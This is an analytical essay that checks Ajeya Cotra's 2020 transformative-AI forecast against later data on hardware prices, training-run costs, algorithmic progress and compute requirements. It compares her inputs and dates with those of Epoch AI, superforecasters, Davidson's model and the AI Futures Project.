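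The corrected forecast was too high mainly because hardware price-performance improved more slowly after 2020 than Cotra expected. An A100 bought for $12,000 in 2020, with the same doubling for other costs and the 50% utilisation she assumed in 2022, gave about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to her corrected starting figure of 9.4 × 10¹⁷. She expected that figure to quadruple by 2025. After inflation, the H100 at its 2025 price offered 1.8 times the A100's speed per dollar, and the GB200 offered 3.2 times.

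### The verdict of 2023

Two years earlier, Hadshar had thought even the corrected figure looked too low, because the best value in Epoch AI's hardware data at the time was 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

That value is for a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, which cost $999 and has a peak speed of about 61 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Epoch AI assumes the card runs at full speed for two full years, which gives 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Adjusting for inflation brings this close to Epoch AI's number. Epoch AI left out power, cooling and replacements, noting that companies publish too little data to estimate them.

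At 40% utilisation, the card gives 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, less than half of Cotra's corrected forecast, not counting the cost of the rest of the computer. Epoch AI warned that some chips with good price-performance have connections too slow, or reliability too poor, for industrial clusters. Applying its method to an H100's 16-bit speed and 2023 price of $30,000 gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per 2020 dollar. So even at peak speed and with no other costs, the chip that developers were buying for large runs had not reached the level Cotra forecast for 2025.

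The gaming card is a reasonable test of the superforecasters' retail-price forecast but a poor test of Cotra's forecast, which was about training at an AI company. The 2023 verdict was right about the superforecasters and about Cotra's original figure, but wrong about the corrected figure.

### The cost of one run

When Cotra wrote her report, the most expensive training run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, and cost about $1 million. She guessed that some company had already completed an unpublished run two to eight times as large. She thought it "quite likely" that a single run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

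Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 implied that spending would keep rising but more slowly, doubling about every 13 months. Hadshar recounts that Cotra thought this was consistent with a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which had found that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every three to four months. Later work with more data found a doubling time of about six months. Companies such as Google could easily afford a billion-dollar run. She also thought excitement about deep learning was strong enough for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that would earn little at first. Her conservative forecast was $300 million. In August 2022, after technology shares fell, she called a billion-dollar run by 2025 "a little less likely" than before but did not give a new figure.

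| Forecast | Nearest known run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: $20 million by the end of 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million |
| Cotra: $80 million by the end of 2021 | GPT-4, trained in 2022 | About $50 million |
| Superforecasters: $35 million by the end of 2024 | GPT-4, trained in 2022 | About $50 million |
| Cotra: $1 billion by 2025 | Grok 4, 2025 | $490 million |

The costs in the last column are outside estimates. The GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate from 2023, and it fits later data. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month and finds that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4.

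Cotra's forecasts were too high at every date, by a factor of about four in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025. Her conservative forecast of $300 million for 2025 was closer than her main one, since Grok 4 cost about $395 million in the same dollars. Her forecasts also covered runs that companies never publish, which could explain part of the error. If unpublished runs were still two to eight times larger than published ones, GPT-3 would be consistent with an unpublished $20 million run in 2020, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

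The superforecasters did much worse. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% range from $10 million to $70 million, and OpenAI had probably passed the median before the tournament closed. Many of them had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Their teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that a shortage of data would keep language models small, and that some recent spending had been for status. Hadshar adds that the teams did not mention unreleased models, although the question's rules counted them.

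The forecasters' error is partly excusable, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended and published nothing about GPT-4 until the following March. But Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, which should have made $70 million look low as an upper limit for 2024. Their median forecasts also imply that spending doubles only every 8.4 years, which would put the largest training run of 2025 at $38 million, a tenth of what Grok 4 cost.

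No publicly known training run had cost $1 billion by the summer of 2026. Poleg's chart, whose latest entry is from July, still shows the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A run is not a budget

These sums are much smaller than the figures in news about AI companies because those figures measure something else, usually the price of a cluster or a company's total spending on computation.

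A training run costs much less than the cluster it uses. A developer needs about 100,000 chips to complete 246 million H100-hours in 100 days. At $50,000 each, including everything needed to install them, the chips cost $5 billion. But the run uses them for only 100 days out of perhaps four years, so only a small part of that price counts towards its cost. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead defines investment in the largest run as the purchase price of the whole cluster. It puts the clusters then under construction at around $10 billion and extrapolates to $200 billion in 2030. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 would be far too low as a cluster price, but she was forecasting the cost of a run.

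Total budgets are larger still. A November 2026 summary among Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These budgets also cover experiments and running models for customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending separates the final run behind each released model from the "derisking runs" that researchers use to prepare for it.

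A model's final training run can be a small share of its developer's spending. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it labels the estimate speculative. If Anthropic paid as much per operation as xAI did for Grok 4, the run cost around $150 million. Epoch AI also reports that in December 2025 Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss, which implies $9.7 billion in spending. The run would be less than 2% of that.

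In 2020 Cotra thought an entire project cost 10 to 100 times as much as the computation for its final training run, and she expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs grew more expensive. A tenth of OpenAI's budget for 2026 would pay for a $5 billion run. The leading companies could afford a billion-dollar run by then, but we can't tell from their budgets whether any of them has done one.

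### The largest runs

The first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. *Power & grid demand*, an online tracker that reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, lists Grok 3 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁶ and Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra's original forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ is in the middle of this group, so it makes little difference whether "by 2025" means the start or end of the year.

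These estimates are rough because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. The estimates of Grok 4's total computation and chip-hours are consistent only if each H100 averaged about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 57% of its peak speed at 16 bits. That is high for a large cluster, though xAI may have done part of the work at 8 bits. At 40% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure would then be slightly too high instead of slightly too low, but still very close.

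Her corrected figures imply a run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost eight times as large as Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity around the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish such a run in about nine weeks at 40% utilisation. But OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments during that time, and to make chips at many sites work together on one model.

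Grok 4's training run was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of in the autumn of 2026, even though Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the record should have reached 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP or more by November 2026.

Developers may have carried out larger runs in secret. Anthropic's spending on computation has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so they could have paid for larger runs, and Epoch AI's list of the largest known runs may be missing models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers may also have used their extra computation for other purposes. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of what it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier. A company that can get a better model from a smaller run has less reason to carry out a record-size one. The public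 evidence isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

### Accurate inputs or cancelling errors?

Measured against Grok 4, Cotra's original figure for spending was 2.5 times too high and her figure for FLOP per dollar was 3.2 times too low. These errors mostly offset each other, so the implied training run was only 20% too small. Correcting the hardware price in 2022 made the result worse. The new figure for FLOP per dollar was three times too high, about as far off as the old one, but it now compounded the overestimate of spending instead of offsetting it.

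The size of the two errors depends on what xAI paid for computation. At $3.34 an hour, the price in SemiAnalysis' composite index in spring 2025, Grok 4 would have cost $660 million in 2020 dollars and a dollar would have bought 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra's errors would shrink to factors of 1.5 and 1.9. The number of operations in the run would stay the same, because multiplying cost by FLOP per dollar cancels out the hourly price. The good match on the size of the run is therefore more certain than either error.

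Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that Cotra had been "pretty close" on both spending and FLOP per dollar. That verdict is about each input's annual growth rate, so the forecast level for a particular year could still be off by a factor of two or three. If prices halve every 2.5 years, an error of that size equals about three to four years of falling prices.

The match also depends on choosing 2025 as the year to compare. Cotra's $20 million for the largest training run in 2020, at her original 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, implies 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³. Her forecast started more than six times too high but then grew more slowly than actual training runs did, and the two happened to cross in 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, her largest run grew 200-fold, or 2.9 times a year, while the real one grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.4 times a year.

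After that year she expected growth to slow, with spending doubling every two years until 2040. Combined with her halving time for prices, this multiplies the compute of the largest run by 1.9 each year. Her path reaches 10²⁷ FLOP between mid-2026 and mid-2027, depending on whether the 2025 figure is for the start or the end of that year. A forecasting question on the same threshold, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), closes on 1 June 2027.

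## If the hardware forecast was close, why do the forecast dates now look late to many?

The main reason is algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Cotra assumed that this requirement would fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but many later estimates are closer to 3. Many forecasters also think transformative AI needs less computation than she estimated. Hardware prices matter much less. If they halve every 1.7 years instead of every 2.5, her median date is only about six years earlier. Whether her dates are too late is still unresolved. In 2026 a large panel of experts gave a median of 2050, the same as hers in 2020.

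### What the dates refer to

Cotra's own median for transformative AI was about 2050 when she released her report. Epoch AI puts the model's median at 2052. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

She had partly changed what she was forecasting. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. She also thought such a model could learn mostly from short tasks, which reduces the compute needed for training.

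Tom Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by adding feedback. AI that can do part of AI research speeds up that research, and AI that earns money attracts investment. The model's milestone is full automation, when AI could do every task people were paid for in 2020, at a competitive cost and after at most a year of preparation. Davidson's main scenario reached it around 2040, though Astral Codex Ten gives the model's median as 2043.

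The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 on when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters both gave this an 80% chance of happening this century. Assuming it does, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts see a 50% chance would be roughly the late 2050s.

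At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

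| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 2040 |
| Davidson's model | 2023 | Full automation | About 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that general AI exists | 2050, if this century |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |

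The last two rows don't strictly contradict each other, because their milestones differ. A laboratory could automate its own research years before AI outperforms professionals in every office job, and the tenfold faster economic growth in Cotra's definition might take even longer. But the AI Futures Project expects these stages to follow quickly. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's dates.

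The evidence behind the 2027 forecast is recent and imprecise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The panel answered months before this estimate came out, and the panel's near-term forecasts also look slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

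According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026*, nearly all the forecasters it follows who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 13% chance of general AI by 2070. Superforecasters in 2026 gave it about a 40% chance by 2047. The two groups answered different questions, but the change is still very large.

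### Crox's update of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model. In the original, effective compute grew by about 2.5 times a year. Crox raised this to about 12 times using Epoch AI's measurements.

Crox also lowered the training requirement. Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods. He expected AI to need about six orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Covering the rest of Davidson's gap from there takes a little over five orders of magnitude, so Crox's requirement was 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

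| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement moved the date further than the faster growth did. This is easy to miss in Astral Codex Ten's account, which says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers cover only the growth rates, and with them alone the date is late 2034. (The year 2030 is the average of Crox's scenarios, all of which include the lower requirement.)

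The growth rates are based on measurements, but the 2.5% is closer to a guess. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and said the figure was hard to ground in data. He relied mainly on METR's tests, in which the best models of late 2024 matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task. Benchmark tasks are better defined than a researcher's job, so this is weak evidence for any particular percentage. Crox's aggressive scenario started from 10% and reached full automation by the end of 2026. That will not happen, since even the AI Futures Project now expects the replacement of AI researchers in 2027. His central scenario reaches full automation in 2028, which is still possible.

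### Which input grew faster than expected

Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten makes a similar comparison but finds a smaller gap. It puts the annual growth in effective compute at 3.6 times in the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson and 10.7 times in Epoch AI's data. Dividing each figure by its rate of algorithmic progress gives the growth in physical computation.

| Yearly multiple | Forecast, Alexander | Measured, Alexander | Forecast, Crox | Measured, Crox |
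|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 12 |

The measured columns nearly agree. The gap between 10.7 and 12 comes from rounding and from slightly different estimates of how fast training runs have grown. (The 3.6 in Alexander's measured column is physical computation only, and it matches his forecast total by coincidence.)

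The forecast columns differ more, probably because they describe different periods. In Cotra's figures, the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor of 2.9 a year until 2025 and 1.9 a year afterwards. Algorithmic progress adds a further factor of 1.3 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.8 a year in the earlier period and 2.4 in the later one. Alexander's 3.6 is close to the earlier rate and Crox's 2.5 to the later one.

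Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, if we use Alexander's totals. If we use Crox's, it accounts for a little over half, and physical computation accounts for the rest.

Crox estimates that spending on physical computation grows about 2.5 times a year and that hardware becomes 1.35 to 1.6 times more cost-effective. Multiplied together, these rates imply that physical computation grows 3.4 to 4.0 times a year, whereas Epoch AI's total is 4 to 5 times. Longer training runs could account for the difference, which ranges from nothing to almost 50% a year.

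Neither spending nor run length can keep growing like this. If the cost of the largest run grew 2.5-fold every year for a decade after Grok 4, it would reach almost $4 trillion. Crox therefore modeled growth in computation as slowing from 2025.

Over ten years, a halving time of 1.7 years instead of 2.5 makes computation 3.7 times cheaper than Cotra forecast, a difference of 0.6 orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year instead of 1.3 adds up to a difference of 3.6 orders of magnitude over the same period, or a factor of about 4,300. Measured in orders of magnitude, the algorithmic discrepancy is six times as large as the hardware one.

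### Changing one input at a time

How far each discrepancy moves the date depends on Cotra's training requirement. She combined six weighted estimates of it and assumed that better methods would lower each one at its own rate until no further improvement was possible.

| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 | Halving time of the requirement | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
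| Computation by one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Network as large as the information in the human genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
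| Computation by all animals' brains during evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that the true requirement is higher than all of these.

A simplified version of the model is enough to compare the inputs. It starts from Cotra's original figures for prices and spending in 2025. Spending doubles every two years at first, then levels off towards 1% of the American economy, and the other inputs also level off gradually. Each of the six estimates becomes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, chosen to match Cotra's results.

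The simplified model gives an 8% probability that someone can afford a transformative model by 2030, 45% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar lists Cotra's own figures as 8%, 46% and 78%. The medians below could each be off by a year or two.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| None (price halves every 2.5 years) | 2053 |
| Price halves every 1.7 years | 2048 |
| Price halves every 4.1 years | 2064 |
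| Starting price as corrected in 2022 | 2048 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, same limits | 2051 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, no limits | 2033 |
| Training requirement 10 times lower | 2047 |
| Training requirement 10,000 times lower | 2035 |

Varying the halving time from the fastest recent measurement to the superforecasters' forecast moves the median by about 16 years. Most of that shift comes from halving times longer than prices have shown. Shortening the halving time from 2.5 to 1.7 years accounts for five or six years of the shift, and only this part could help explain why Cotra's dates now look late. The effect is smaller if the true halving time is closer to 2.1 years.

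Hardware matters even less if methods improve quickly. With algorithmic progress of 3 times a year and no limits, shortening the halving time from 2.5 to 1.7 years brings the date forward by only about half a year, because the other inputs reach the requirement before the price difference has time to build up.

The table also qualifies Alexander's conclusion that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current views. Correcting only the rate moves the median by two or three years, because methods soon reach the limits she set on their improvement. At 3 times a year, they improve a thousandfold in a little over six years, so they would have reached the limit for her most heavily weighted estimate by 2026. To get a date in the early 2030s, a forecaster must also believe that improvement will continue well past those limits. Six years of fast progress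 show that her rate was too low but give little evidence of where the improvement will end.

Hadshar's version of the model uses the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and methods, and has a median of about 2090. A halving time of 4.1 years on its own accounts for about 11 of the extra years. Most of the remaining delay arises because the superforecasters expected spending to grow much more slowly.

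### Where the low estimate came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the classifier that set the standard in 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

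She also relied on Christiano's reading of an older study of six areas of computing, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened these figures to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the estimate, for reasons that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like image classification, but not on a transformative model, since none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement, and a gain in one would not carry over to the others. She warned that the size of the adjustment was a matter of judgement and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

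The adjustment explains less than a third of the gap. If she had used 1.7 times a year unadjusted, her forecast would have gained 1.1 orders of magnitude over ten years, out of the 3.6 that separate a rate of 1.3 times a year from 3 times a year. The other 2.5 arise because the study itself gave a lower rate than later work. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress depends heavily on the task. By the late 2010s, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet-level image recognition, but there were still plenty to find for the most advanced language models.

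Image recognition may have improved faster than Hernandez and Brown found. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given result was halving every nine months. The superforecasters' answers to a question about image classifiers implied a halving time of 1.6 years. This was the only input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra.

### How fast do methods really improve?

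The threefold figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

The 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes both figures. It estimates that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, which is the rate Cotra assumed. This estimate excludes the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

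The essay argues that Epoch AI's figure may include gains that come from scale rather than better methods. Suppose the Transformer was twice as efficient as the older design for the small models of 2018 and twenty times as efficient for the large models of 2025. A researcher comparing the two years would record a further tenfold improvement in methods, even if nobody had changed the Transformer. The essay also suggests that Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. If a company buys new chips that work with shorter numbers and adapts its software to use them, the saving can appear under both hardware and algorithms.

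The objection to Epoch AI's figure changes what the figure means more than how forecasts should use it. Cotra's model requires an estimate of how much better off a developer with a huge budget is than one using 2020 methods. An advantage that grows with scale still helps that developer, no matter when the method behind it was invented. But the advantage would stop growing if training runs stopped getting larger, so a forecaster who expects computation to level off should not assume that methods will keep improving by a factor of 3 each year.

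The essay also cites GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in early 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that the reduction could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better training data. Only the split is a rough guess. The hardware factor is consistent with a 30% yearly rise in the computation a dollar buys, which compounds to about 6 over seven years.

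Everything other than hardware then accounts for a factor of 100 in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. This total is the relevant one for forecasting dates, because a gain from better data moves the date as much as an equal gain from better algorithms. The yearly rate is about midway between Cotra's 1.3 and Epoch AI's 3 on a logarithmic scale. In the simplified model, improvement of 1.9 times a year without limits gives a median of 2038. Even on this sceptical account, methods improved much faster than Cotra assumed, although GPT-2 is very weak by present standards and progress on stronger models may differ.

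Other measurements are far above 3. From 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to match an earlier model's score on a set of common benchmarks fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year. But this measures how quickly models that use less computation catch up with the leading ones. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one and tune it to well-known tests. Neither helps much with building a model that can do what no existing model can, which is what matters for transformative AI.

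### How much computation is enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has long argued that the training requirement matters more than all the other inputs. He says that replacing only the distribution of requirements in Cotra's model with one he finds reasonable moves the median to about 2030. In the simplified model, the median falls in 2030 only if the requirement is almost six orders of magnitude lower than hers. That is a drastic change, but it fits within the 22 orders of magnitude her estimate covered.

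Alexander thinks the choice among Cotra's six estimates hardly matters, because the high and low ones cancel out. The simplified model supports this, since its median with only the estimate for feedback after hours or days is 2050, three years earlier than with all six. But the small difference shows only that her average is close to her middle estimate. Averaging doesn't help if all six are too high for a shared reason, such as an overestimate of the brain's computing power.

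Kokotajlo made his argument in reply to Hadshar's comparison with the superforecasters, which left the compute requirement unchanged. Hadshar answered that the other inputs still matter to anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, since they move the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Both are right, and they disagree about how much confidence the distribution deserves. A critic of Kokotajlo objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition determines the date and the parameters are chosen afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that intuition still plays a central part.

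Newer forecasts estimate the compute requirement from what AI can already do. Epoch AI's 2023 scaling-law model, for example, does this and also uses more recent data for its other inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. Epoch AI presents these settings as extrapolations of past trends, not as its staff's considered view.

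The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on coding ability. Its original model measured ability by the length of the programming tasks AI could complete, and estimated how much effective compute it would take to reach tasks long enough that a company could do without human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that nobody knows what length that is, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how quickly this gain doubles and extend the trend until the gain is large enough that AI could replace the programmers.

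This has an advantage over comparing computers with brains, because each new model provides fresh data. But it still extrapolates from AI that helps programmers to AI that replaces them, and small differences in the doubling time add up over that period. It also measures progress towards automated coding, a narrower goal than Cotra's, which accounts for part of the difference between the dates.

### Single values and early dates

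Hobbhahn argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used one fixed value each for the price halving time and the rate of algorithmic progress. He was right about algorithmic progress, but the price halving time makes almost no difference for early dates.

In the simplified model, Cotra's inputs give a 16% chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2035. Giving equal weight to halving times of 1.7, 2.5 and 4.1 years leaves this at 16%, because the faster and slower cases offset each other and ten years is too short for them to diverge much. If she had instead kept her own view of algorithmic progress but allowed a one-in-four chance of 3 times a year without limits, the probability would have risen to 27%, even without any better data on the true rate.
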